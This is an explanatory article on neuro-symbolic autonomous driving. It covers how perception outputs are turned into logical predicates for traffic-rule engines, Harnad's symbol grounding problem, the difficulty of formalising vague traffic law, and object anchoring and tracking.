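# Connecting neural perception to symbolic rules in autonomous driving: interfaces, domain-specific languages and symbol grounding

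## What a neuro-symbolic driving system is and what it means to ground a symbol

A self-driving car must turn measurements from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into steering, throttle and braking. A neuro-symbolic driving system splits this job between two kinds of program. A neural network, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on example data, turns the measurements into statements such as "the light is red". A symbolic program then applies written rules to those statements to determine what the car should do, or whether a planned move is allowed.

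Someone has to choose the statements and then make sure, for example, that the system treats "the light is red" as true exactly when the light is red. The second task is the driving version of the symbol grounding problem, an older question in cognitive science about how a symbol gets connected to the thing it stands for, rather than only to other symbols.

### The driving pipeline and the places for rules in it

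Engineers have usually built driving software as a chain of modules. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for making such systems easier to test, describes four. Perception detects obstacles, recognises traffic lights and locates the car. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users, planning computes the car's own path, and control converts that path into steering and braking commands. The planning module applies traffic law. The survey *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) divides planning into three steps. The mission step picks the route, the behavioural step handles the current situation, including traffic rules and other road users, and the motion step avoids collisions from moment to moment. A rule about stopping for pedestrians belongs to the behavioural step.

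Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, blame the chain's hand-made interfaces and rules for failures in complex or rare situations, and point out that perception errors grow as they pass down the chain. The main alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor data straight to a trajectory or to control commands. It has no hand-made interfaces, but without them an engineer has no place to look up whether the car had registered the pedestrian.

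A driving system can apply symbolic rules at several points. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a system that applies them between perception and planning. The system rewrites the perception output as logical facts, a logic solver called Clingo picks a discrete decision, such as yielding with a target speed of zero, and a neural planner draws a matching trajectory. The robotaxi company Waymo applies rules after planning, using a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) describes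 a system that applies rules during training, where a rule checker scores candidate actions and the driving network learns from the scores.

Not all of these are strictly neuro-symbolic. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet describe the field as "the engineering of interfaces" between statistical learners and explicit symbolic representations. They count a system as neuro-symbolic only if symbolic structures with defined semantics take a direct part in learning or inference. Waymo calls its checking layer AI-based, so it is unclear whether that layer qualifies. The simplest arrangement that clearly qualifies is a cascade, in which a symbolic stage uses the output of a neural stage.

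### Why engineers want both

A driving system needs a neural part because nobody can specify by hand which patterns of pixels make up a pedestrian. Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues report in *Neuro-Symbolic Robotics* that manually coded symbolic systems could not cope with the variety of a robot's surroundings and broke under small changes that their designers had not foreseen.

The argument for symbolic rules is that people can read them, compare them with the law and change them. If a legislature gives priority to pedestrians who are waiting to cross as well as those already crossing, an engineer can add one condition to the rule, provided that the system can already detect waiting pedestrians. A network that learned from older driving would need new examples. Zheng and colleagues add that a deterministic decision step lets engineers use formal verification and testing techniques developed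 over decades.

Dagda and colleagues show what learning from examples alone can miss. They first trained a model to imitate an automated expert driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. It passed 92.9% of the rule checks overall, but it broke one rule, giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, every time the rule applied. After further training with the rule checker's scores, the best version showed no violations of that rule in the test and passed 97.6% of checks overall. The test used only about 3,600 simulated images, included no driving in a live simulation, and checked giving way only by whether the car began to slow down. Dagda and colleagues attribute another failure, on icy roads, to the expert, whose own driving did not always comply with the rules. This explanation seems right and general, since a model that copies an expert well will also copy its violations.

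Some developers and researchers question this approach, at least in part. Waymo says that the industry's early systems, built from specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians or traffic lights, became unmaintainable as they grew. It now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant in a scene. Wei and AbdAlmageed, who favour rules, concede that nobody can list by hand all the rules that real traffic requires. Reducing a scene to a short list of statements also discards most of what a camera records, and people disagree about whether being able to check the system justifies that loss.

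Waymo uses both learned and symbolic representations. The parts of its main model exchange learned embeddings (long lists of numbers with no human-readable meaning), and the model also produces objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), these explicit outputs make validation possible while the car drives. Waymo has a commercial interest in arguing that bigger models are not enough. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued this in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and Axios observed that a long, slow race would reward the company's head start. Even so, Waymo has kept a layer of named objects after more than 200 million driverless miles.

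### One rule and four terms

A single rule can carry the definitions: *stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is crossing or waiting to cross.*

The wording about pedestrians comes from the United Kingdom's Highway Code. One condition that Dagda and colleagues took from the Code covers pedestrians crossing or waiting to cross a road that the car is turning into or out of, and others cover zebra crossings and light-controlled crossings. The rule above drops these distinctions, so it is stricter than the Code and would halt a car for anyone waiting at any kerb.

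A **predicate** is a named statement about the scene that is either true or false. The rule needs three: `red_light`, `pedestrian_crossing` and `pedestrian_waiting`. (Many papers say "concept" for the same thing.) The **vocabulary** is the full list of predicates that the rules may use, here just those three. With them the rule becomes a formula, in which ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "if and only if":

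stop ⇔ `red_light` ∨ `pedestrian_crossing` ∨ `pedestrian_waiting`

The English sentence covers only half of this, because it specifies when the car should stop but not what it should do otherwise, and a program needs both. The "only if" half is a simplification, since a real car also has to stop for a fallen tree. Three predicates have eight possible combinations of true and false. The result is "go" when all three are false and "stop" in the other seven cases.

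The **rule engine** is the program that applies the written rules to the predicates. Wei and AbdAlmageed use Clingo, which returns a decision. Dagda and colleagues use a logic program called PyReason to work out which rules apply, and their checker returns a verdict on a candidate action: violated (scored −1), inactive (0) or satisfied (+1).

The **interface** is the vocabulary together with the procedure that computes each predicate from the network's output. Its form varies between systems. Dagda and colleagues give the camera image to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and outputs text, and instruct it to fill in a list of true-or-false values. The instructions require these values to be consistent. For example, if the model marks someone as crossing, it must also mark a pedestrian as present. Wei and AbdAlmageed write one fact for each object, with its category,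 distance, speed, heading and a few other properties, so that their rules can refer to numbers.

In other systems the network outputs probabilities. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image to which the network assigns a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. If the two are independent, under a rule that the car must stop for either one, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (0.1 × 0.8), or 0.92.

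All the advantages of rules depend on predicates that match the actual scene. Suppose the light is green and a woman is standing at the kerb, about to cross. If the interface sets `pedestrian_waiting` to true and the other two predicates to false, the engine returns "stop". If the network misses her, all three are false and the engine returns "go". The engine has made no logical mistake, so reading the rule would not reveal the fault. Compliance scores have the same problem. If a checker's input omits a waiting pedestrian, it treats the rule as inactive and records no violation, which is why Dagda and colleagues state that their verdicts hold for the scene information supplied.

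### Harnad's problem

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) is about theories of the mind, and it criticizes the view that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He defined a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, combined by explicit rules that depend only on those shapes, which people can systematically interpret as being about something. Arithmetic is a simple example. In an encyclopedia entry of the same title, Harnad (2003) remarks that the numerals in a running desk calculator are as meaningless as numerals on a page, and take on meaning only in people's minds.

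A rule engine fits this description closely. If engineers rename `red_light` to `p1` throughout the rules and the interface, the car drives exactly as before, but the rules are harder for them to read.

Harnad's best-known illustration is a person trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so looking them up never leads to a meaning. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually succeed, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and their experience of the world. Learning Chinese this way as a *first* language seemed impossible to Harnad, and he thought a purely symbolic program was in the same position. Whatever meaning its symbols have is "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads. In a driving system, an engineer could write a thousand lines of definitions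 stating that a red light is a state of a signal, that a signal is a device at a junction, and so on, but none of them would connect the symbol for a red light to an actual lamp.

Even with a camera attached, a symbolic system must still pick out the objects and events that its symbols refer to. This is the hard part of grounding, and Harnad considered it nearly the whole problem of cognition. He thought that saying symbols get their meaning once the system is connected to the world "in the right way" made the problem look trivial.

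Harnad proposed grounding symbols from the bottom up, starting with iconic representations, which are analog copies of sensory input. These are enough to judge whether two inputs look alike, but not to name them, because images of horses blend gradually into images of mules. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things that could be mistaken for them, and names attach to these categories. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, a system can define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. The new symbol is grounded through the old ones, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the categories from examples, adjusting their weights in response to feedback about the right names.

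This looks much like a plan for a neuro-symbolic car. Like the symbol "zebra", `pedestrian_waiting` might be built from simpler symbols, in this case "pedestrian", "at the kerb" and "facing the road". It would inherit both its grounding and its faults from them. If the pedestrian detector fires at life-size figures on advertising boards, every predicate that builds on it may do so too.

Harnad's hybrid, however, was to have no separate symbolic module, because the learned categories would constrain how the system manipulated its symbols. Clingo and PyReason are separate symbolic modules. Engineers keep them separate so that a person can read and replace the rules, but a car built this way carries out only part of Harnad's proposal.

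Philosophers also disagree about what the symbol grounding problem is and what would count as solving it. Harnad's argument resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following a rulebook. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes the two arguments on the grounds that Searle's also applies to neural networks, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic AI, and that Harnad hoped for a solution. Under Searle's assumptions, even a system with cameras and microphones does not understand. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) finds a challenge posed on those terms unsatisfactory because it rules out success in advance. The paper examines reformulations by Luciano Floridi and Luc Steels, then offers its own.

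### Three uses of the word "grounding"

In writing about driving and AI, three uses of the word matter, and authors do not always say which one they intend.

Harnad's use concerns intrinsic meaning: do the symbols mean anything to the system itself, without a person to interpret them?

In the engineering use, a predicate is **correctly grounded** when it is true if and only if the thing it names is present in the scene. The predicate `red_light` fails this test if it misses a red light that is there or reports one that isn't. Marconato and colleagues use the term in this sense when they describe symbol grounding as the problem of connecting perceptual data with abstract concepts, and they warn that a predicate's name doesn't guarantee correct grounding. A network might also set `red_light` to true for pedestrians, and the car would still stop whenever it should. They call this a reasoning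 shortcut.

Roboticists sometimes extend the engineering use slightly. Ugur and colleagues apply the phrase to the difficulty of choosing symbols in advance that suit a robot's sensory experience, since a logically correct plan can fail because its symbols are too coarse. This can happen even when every predicate is correctly grounded. For example, `red_light` may be true exactly when a red light is in view, but that light may govern the next lane rather than the car's own.

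The third use comes from work on language models, where "grounding" an answer often means tying it to a retrieved document, a citation or the output of a tool. Mättas and colleagues call this a looser sense and note that it does not by itself imply a link to the world or guarantee correctness. For example, an assistant that quotes the right paragraph of the Highway Code has grounded its answer in this sense, but may still be wrong about the colour of the traffic light ahead.

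The difference between the first two uses is clearest in a simulator. CARLA can give a rule engine the true state of its scene, including whether a pedestrian is nearby, because the program that draws the pedestrian also records her position. Predicates computed from that record can be correct in every frame and so pass the engineering test. But one part of a program has only copied symbols from another part, so the symbols are still connected only to other symbols, as in Harnad's dictionary.

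Suppose the car drives on a real street, and its camera and network get all three predicates right for ten years. In the 2003 entry, Harnad uses "grounding" for the capacity to pick out the things that symbols refer to, and the car has some of that capacity, for three things. This doesn't settle his question, because his standard was far higher. In the 1990 paper, he asked for a system that can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, on the scale of human ability, and even then he saw "no guarantee" of subjective meaning. In the 2003 entry, he allows that even a robot that lived among people for a lifetime without anyone noticing a difference might mean nothing by its words.

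The reverse case is more familiar. A human driver in fog mistakes a red light for a green one. She knows what a red light is, so her symbol is grounded in Harnad's sense, but her `red_light` is false when it should be true. This failure is the one that matters to the person on the crossing, and engineers can measure it by comparing predicates with scenes. From here on, "grounding" therefore has the engineering sense unless otherwise noted.

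## Choosing the predicates: from traffic law to a list of things to detect

To build a vocabulary, an engineer lists every condition in a legal rule and decides which should become predicates. Some conditions can be checked using a map or the car's route. The rest must be checked using sensors, and lawmakers often worded them in terms that a judge can apply more easily than a program can.

### The pedestrian rule, condition by condition

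The Highway Code condition behind the example rule requires that there is a person, she is on foot, the car is turning, she is at the road it is turning into or leaving, and she is crossing or waiting to cross. The planned route contains the turn, and a map can supply the roads. Perception has to detect the person, where she is and what she is doing.

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of Dutch law, Prakken points out that maps miss recent changes to the road and temporary ones, such as directions from a police officer. These changes need their own predicates.

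The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, has a related rule. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, word it as "Stop if pedestrians are using or intend to use a pedestrian crossing." This version applies only at a crossing, so it needs a predicate for the crossing as well as the pedestrian. Prakken observes that traffic law hardly ever mentions road users' mental states, which helps programmers, but this rule refers to an intention. A camera cannot record an intention, so the designer has to pick visible signs of it.

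ROAD, a set of 22 annotated driving videos, has a label for people waiting to cross. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, give its definition: the agent is on a pavement, stationary, and facing the road. The definition contains no figures, since people applied it by eye. A program that computes the predicate from tracked positions needs figures, for example these, which are invented for illustration:

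`pedestrian_waiting` ⇔ on the pavement ∧ within 1.5 m of the kerb ∧ body turned to within 45° of the road ∧ speed below 0.2 m/s for at least 1 s

The formula replaces the legal phrase with a position, an orientation and a length of time (∧ means "and"), and each can give the wrong result. A man waiting for a bus at the kerb meets all four conditions but doesn't intend to cross. A woman who walks up to a zebra crossing without pausing intends to use it, but she never stands still, so the predicate stays false until she is in the road and `pedestrian_crossing` applies. A pedestrian who turns sideways to look for a gap in the traffic may fail the orientation test.

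The time condition also has a drawback, because a car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres in the second the program takes to establish that someone is standing still. A shorter period would let the car react sooner, but the car would also stop for people who pause briefly at the kerb and then walk on.

### Open texture and invented thresholds

Lawyers call terms like "safe" and "reasonable" open-textured, meaning that no definition settles in advance every case to which they apply. Laws use such terms partly on purpose, because courts need room to judge cases that nobody foresaw, often with incomplete evidence. But an autonomous car has to apply these terms before it acts, rather than after the event as a court does.

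Prakken searched the Dutch traffic regulations for such terms. The broadest is a general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic. Others include the bans on making "unnecessary noise" and on using the hard shoulder except in an "emergency", and the duty to keep right "as much as possible", which he thinks must mean as far as is reasonable in the circumstances. He lists separately the terms that people apply easily but a machine might not, such as the duty to give way to persons who move with difficulty. This second list also includes the rule that a car must stop at a yellow light unless it is so close that stopping is "not reasonably possible".

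German law has a similar rule, but formalizing it takes a numerical threshold. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) requires a car to stop at yellow if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². At 50 km/h, ignoring reaction time, that means stopping if the junction is more than about 24 metres away. With a limit of 3 m/s², the distance would be 32 metres. A car between those distances when the light turns yellow would break the rule by driving on under the 4 m/s² limit, but not under the 3 m/s² limit.

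An earlier paper from the same group, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, shows how many such figures a small set of rules needs. It has a whole table of what it calls user-defined parameters. Braking becomes "abrupt" beyond 2 m/s². A car passing slower traffic on its left may in some cases drive only at a "slightly higher speed", which means less than 20 km/h faster. For the safe distance to the car in front, the formula is

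d = v²/2a − v′²/2a′ + v·t

where v and a are the speed and hardest braking of the following car, v′ and a′ those of the leading car, and t the follower's reaction time. The paper sets a to 10 m/s², a′ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds, a figure for an automated car. With both cars at 108 km/h, the required gap is about 11 metres. If t were one second, it would be about 32 metres. The physics is sound in both cases, but the legal word "safe" has taken on a threefold range that depends on one input.

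A threshold that works on one road can also fail on another. Prakken reports that California police stopped a Google self-driving car for holding up traffic at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Maierhofer and colleagues count a vehicle as impeding traffic only if it is at least 15 m/s (about 34 mph) below the speed it could be driving. That threshold may be sensible on German interstates, for which they chose it, but it would have missed the Google car, which was only 11 mph below the limit.

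Prakken doesn't think open texture makes the task hopeless. Traffic law is more precise than most law, because strangers have to coordinate at speed, and Dutch traffic law is also fairly short and stable. Designers also only need a policy that keeps the car within the legal meaning of a vague term, not a full account of that meaning. He suggests that government and industry could agree on such policies as standards. This approach seems right for a term like "safe distance", where a car can leave more room than any court would demand. It helps less with `pedestrian_waiting`, because stopping for everyone near a kerb is cautious towards pedestrians but could amount to impeding traffic under Dutch law.

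Another way to handle vagueness is to write two versions of each rule. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for German motorway rules, in a paper in the workshop volume edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2023), *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*. The German rule on distance says that drivers must "generally" leave enough room to stop. The exceptions include vehicles in a convoy and cars moving off after a wait in traffic, but nobody can list them all. So one version of the rule detects definite compliance and applies to every pair of vehicles outside a convoy. The other detects definite violations and applies only to pairs outside a convoy that are also moving faster than 10 m/s. A car that follows too closely at 5 m/s is therefore classed as neither definitely compliant nor definitely in violation.

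The same could be done for pedestrians. The car would use a loose predicate, true of anyone standing within three metres of the kerb, to decide when to slow down. An examiner would use a strict one to identify when the car had plainly ignored somebody. This approach requires more predicates and leaves cases between the two in which the system can't determine whether the car complied.

### What researchers have formalised so far

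Most projects separate writing a rule as a formula from defining the terms in it. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first codified each rule as a formula over undefined statements such as "keeps a safe distance", then concretised it by defining each statement exactly in terms of position, speed and acceleration. They did the second step in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) kept this division for rules on dual carriageways and added a legal analysis before it.

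Maierhofer and colleagues turn traffic law into formal rules in four steps. First, they extract the rules from statutes, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Second, they rewrite each rule in precise everyday language, so that a lawyer can check it before they translate it into logic. Third, they pull out the predicates and functions, which form the vocabulary, and define them in a modular way so that later rules can reuse them. Finally, they combine these into formulas in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and duration of events.

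The interstate rules were tested on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. About 63% kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. The violations may reflect careless driving, or some of the formulas may differ from how a court would interpret the law. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because no lawyer judged the same recordings.

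The German Aerospace Center's project is the most informative about scale. Westhofen and colleagues, working with a carmaker, a law firm and a software company, identified over 160 rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms. The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms. About half were "observable entities", such as vehicles, that the team assumed a perception system could recognise. The other half were atoms, meaning predicates and functions built from those entities. Fewer than 60 atoms could not be fully formalised, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. But these atoms recur across the rules, so only 62% of the formalised rules were complete. The team then built checkers for only 26 rules and tested them in simulation.

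Westhofen and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as the congruence problem, which is that the lawyer and the system have to use the same words with the same meanings. An engineer might train a detector for `vehicle` on pictures of cars, lorries and buses, while the lawyer's definition also covers vehicles on rails. Even if the detector classified everything as the engineer intended, the car could still drive too close to a tram. Whether a predicate is correctly grounded therefore depends on whose definition one uses, and Westhofen and colleagues don't expect perfect agreement to be achievable for traffic rules.

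ROAD-R adds 243 logical requirements to the ROAD videos, which are annotated with 41 labels for agents, actions and places. The requirements limit which labels can occur together, rather than stating traffic laws. The great majority are simple exclusions, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because pedestrians don't always do so. Of about two trillion possible label combinations, the requirements allow just under five million. Six neural networks trained on the videos broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions.

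The requirements were first written by hand, then reduced by removing those that followed from others and any that the human annotations violated. Because of this last filter, the final list reflects the annotators' habits as well as what can happen on the road. It leaves out the requirement that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some annotations contained that error. It also includes the requirement that a cyclist cannot brake. The braking label's definition mentions lit brake lights, which is probably why no annotator ever gave it to a cyclist.

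Other researchers start from a driving ontology, a formal catalogue of categories and relations in which, for instance, a bus is a kind of vehicle and one vehicle can be in front of another. The observable entities in Westhofen's project form such an ontology. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) reports that ontologies work well in structured places such as intersections but poorly in unseen situations, and that the manual work they require limits how far they scale. Published templates such as ASAM OpenXOntology, an industry standard for traffic concepts, save some of that work but don't connect the categories to sensor data. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain* (Gilpin and Ilievski) mentions the same problem with CYC, a decades-old attempt to write down common sense, whose concepts people found hard to match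 to actual situations.

*Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) uses one of the larger rule sets, with 152 rules extracted from the California Driver Handbook. One example rule makes a vehicle stop when a pedestrian is in an intersection on its path, which covers pedestrians who are crossing but not those waiting to cross. The experiments start from written descriptions of each scene, which keeps perception errors out of them.

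| Work | Source | Size | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues | German overtaking law | 3 rules | Overtaking only |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, interstates | German law, Vienna Convention, court decisions | 9 rules | No junctions |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | German law, court decisions | 5 rules | No pedestrians, cyclists or crossings |
| Westhofen and colleagues | German law for motorways | 111 rules, over 600 terms | 62% of rules complete |
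| Giunchiglia and colleagues | The authors' own knowledge | 243 requirements, 41 labels | Consistency of labels, not law |
| Saz and colleagues | California Driver Handbook | 152 rules | Scene descriptions in place of perception |

The count for Rizaldi and colleagues comes from the review of earlier work in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021), which also lists a project that formalised a single rule, on safe distance. None of these sets comes close to covering a whole traffic code. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, call encoding a whole code "arduous" and note that researchers usually start with a subset. A popular choice is motorways, where there are no pedestrians waiting to cross.

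People did this work by hand, and it needed both lawyers and engineers, but how much labour it took is unknown. Neither the German Aerospace Center's team nor Maierhofer's reports working hours. Giunchiglia and colleagues call the effort of writing 243 requirements "negligible" compared with annotating 22 videos, but they measured neither. Nguyen and colleagues, in the same workshop volume as Westhofen's paper, say that lawyers need a huge amount of time to understand logical notation and write formulas in it, but they also give no figure.

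### Coarse and fine predicates

A designer could replace `pedestrian_waiting` with `pedestrian_near_road`, which a network can detect far more reliably because it only has to detect a person and locate them. But the new predicate groups together people whom the law treats differently, such as a woman about to cross, a man at a bus stop and a jogger on the pavement. A car that stops for all of them will make very little progress on a shopping street.

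Finer predicates follow the law more closely but give the network more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the network judges "on the pavement", "stationary" and "facing the road" correctly 95% of the time each, with independent errors. It will then recognise 0.95³, or about 86%, of the people who are waiting. If the designer drops "facing the road", the figure rises to about 90%, but the car will also stop for people with their backs to the traffic. Real errors are rarely independent, since darkness or a parked van can cause errors in all three judgements at once, so the true figures could be better or worse.

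A single `red_light` predicate would also merge different cases. ROAD separates lights that govern the car's own lane from other lights. Maierhofer and colleagues also ask whether the light is red for the direction in which the car is about to turn. They check for a green arrow sign too, because in Germany it lets a driver turn right at a red light after stopping.

How finely the predicates must distinguish situations depends on the rules that use them. The interstate rules distinguish a congestion, slow-moving traffic and a queue of vehicles, which require at least three vehicles ahead in the lane moving slower than 10, 30 and 60 km/h respectively. Every congestion is therefore also slow-moving traffic, and all slow-moving traffic is also a queue. One rule lists all three as exceptions to the ban on driving faster than the traffic to the left, though "queue" alone would be enough there.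 The vocabulary still needs all three predicates because another rule permits stopping only in a congestion or behind a stationary vehicle, and a third requires drivers to form an emergency lane in a congestion or slow-moving traffic.

In the example rule, `pedestrian_crossing` and `pedestrian_waiting` are worth keeping separate, even though this test would allow merging them. Both lead to "stop", so a single predicate for "a pedestrian has priority" would give identical decisions. But if the car drove somewhere that gives priority only to people already in the road, an engineer could adapt the rule by deleting the `pedestrian_waiting` condition. With a merged predicate, the engineer would have to relabel the training data.

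### New countries, new rules and new sensors

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which Westhofen and colleagues quote, requires a system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so some of a car's rules have to change when it crosses a border. Maierhofer and colleagues say that their predicates adapt easily to other national laws, which is plausible for "in front of" or "in the same lane". But their table of right of way at junctions uses the numbers of German traffic signs and ranks them by German law, so another country needs a new table, and its signs may look different in camera images.

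A predicate takes more work to implement when it names a legal category that the perception network has never learned. For example, Dutch drivers must not cut across military columns or motorised funeral processions. The rule takes one line to write, but the predicate `funeral_procession` needs a definition that a lawyer accepts, training examples, and tests on ordinary lines of slow black cars.

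When adding a rule within one country, the designer must also check whether the existing vocabulary covers it. The intersection rules of Maierhofer and colleagues include the red light, but the paper leaves pedestrians and cyclists to future work, so the other half of the example rule would require new predicates. The designer must also check whether the new rule conflicts with any existing ones. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, the rule to stop at red conflicts with the rule to follow the officer's directions. Dutch law gives the officer priority, but the car can apply that priority only if its vocabulary has a predicate that distinguishes an officer giving directions from any other pedestrian with a raised arm.

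A new sensor can change the predicates even when the law stays the same. Maierhofer and colleagues use the same formula in both papers to define a standstill as a speed close enough to zero to allow for measurement error. The tolerance is 0.01 m/s in the interstate paper and 0.1 m/s in the intersection paper, which used different recordings. One of the interstate rules also limits the car to a speed at which it can stop within its field of view, set at 200 metres, so a sensor with a shorter range lowers the speed the rule allows. Most importantly, the designer has to justify again that the perception system can recognise the entities listed as observable, because the vocabulary depends on that assumption.

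## Computing the predicates from sensor data

For each object it finds in a camera image, a typical object detector outputs a rectangle, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The interface has to convert these outputs into truth values for the predicates that the rule engine uses, such as `pedestrian_waiting`. This conversion code is separate from both the network and the written rules, but a small change in it can change the driving decision from "stop" to "go".

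### From a box to a truth value

The earlier definition of `pedestrian_waiting` requires someone on the pavement, within 1.5 metres of the kerb, facing the road and almost still for a second. The detector might return a box with the class "person" and a confidence of 0.62.

The program first applies a confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the program keeps the box. If it is 0.7, the program discards the box, and no later step can recover the person. A lower threshold lets in more bollards and posters. Detectors also miss many objects. In *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019) ran three off-the-shelf detectors on KITTI, a standard set of driving videos, and the best one found 69% of the cars. Those detectors date from 2015 to 2018 and newer ones do better, but the designer still has to choose a threshold.

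Next, the program must use lidar or the camera's geometry to convert the box from pixels to a position on the road, then compare that position with a map that contains the kerb. At 30 metres, an error of one degree in the direction of the box shifts the person's estimated position sideways by half a metre, which is a third of the 1.5 metres allowed. The program also needs the map to work out which lane a red light governs.

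The condition about standing still needs several frames. If the measured position is off by 5 centimetres between frames 0.1 seconds apart, a motionless person appears to move at 0.5 m/s, well above the limit of 0.2 m/s. Over a full second, the same error amounts to only 0.05 m/s. The program therefore has to link the boxes from about ten frames and treat them as one person. If it loses track of the person halfway and starts a new track, the one-second count restarts.

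The program can only then combine the conditions into a single true or false value. Engineers often use two thresholds, so that a predicate becomes true when its score rises above 0.6, for example, and becomes false again only when the score drops below 0.4. With a single threshold at 0.5, a score that hovers around that value would make the car brake and release several times a second.

### Keeping one symbol on one object

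Roboticists have studied the linking problem as perceptual anchoring. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, defined it as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and sensor data that refer to the same physical object. One of their two test systems was an unmanned aircraft for traffic surveillance. Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, treat anchoring as the part of symbol grounding that deals with particular objects, such as "cup-22", rather than general properties, such as "blue".

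An anchor is a record with a symbol (such as `pedestrian-7` in a driving system), the latest measurements of the object, and a best estimate of its properties. A separate table, the predicate grounding relation, maps measured values to predicates. In *Semantic Relational Object Tracking* (2019), for example, peaks in an object's colour histogram correspond to predicates.

Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a framework with three main operations. "Acquire" creates an anchor when a measurement matches no existing one, "find" looks for an anchor that fits a description, and "track" extends an anchor to the present. In their example, a robot patrols a corridor and inspects rubbish bins with a camera and an electronic nose. Whenever the camera detects a bin again, the robot updates the bin's visual data and keeps the smell it recorded earlier. If someone takes a bin away, the "life" value in its anchor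 falls each time the robot fails to find the bin where it expected one, and the robot deletes the anchor when the value reaches zero.

Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution and concede that it isn't clear when a system should delete an anchor. The timing matters more on a road. If the life value falls quickly, the system may drop a pedestrian from the predicates when she passes behind a parked van, even though she is about to step out, but if it falls slowly, the car may wait for someone who has gone into a shop.

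The class assigned to an object may also change while the object stays the same. *Stream Based Hierarchical* (2009), which applied anchoring to an unmanned aircraft looking for traffic violations, attaches symbols at several levels of a classification hierarchy. The system can make a hypothesis about an object more specific or more general as new data arrive, so it could go back from "bicycle" to "something on the road" and keep the object's history.

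### Inferring that a hidden object still exists

Suchan and colleagues built a system for driving that explains why objects disappear from view. In their opening example, a car turns right across a cyclist's path, and the cyclist vanishes from the camera image and then reappears. A system that processes each frame separately does not represent the cyclist while they are out of view.

They use answer set programming, in which the programmer writes down what counts as an acceptable solution and a solver such as Clingo searches for sets of facts that qualify. The reasoning is abductive, meaning that it goes from an observation to its best explanation.

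For each frame, a Kalman filter, a standard method of predicting motion, estimates where the box of every tracked object should be. The program then scores each predicted box against each new detection by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same height are both 40 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways by 10 pixels, the score is 30/50, or 0.6.

The solver then has to account for every track and every detection. It may assign a detection to a track only if the confidence and the overlap exceed their thresholds and the classes match. It may also start a track, end one, temporarily halt one, or ignore a detection. It must explain each halt by assuming that the object left the field of view, that the detector missed it, or that it went behind another object. It can choose the last explanation only if the two objects' boxes overlap. Among the solutions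 that satisfy all the constraints, it ranks highest those that start and end few tracks and match boxes with a large overlap. So when a car disappears just as another car turns in front of it, the solver will usually treat it as hidden rather than end its track.

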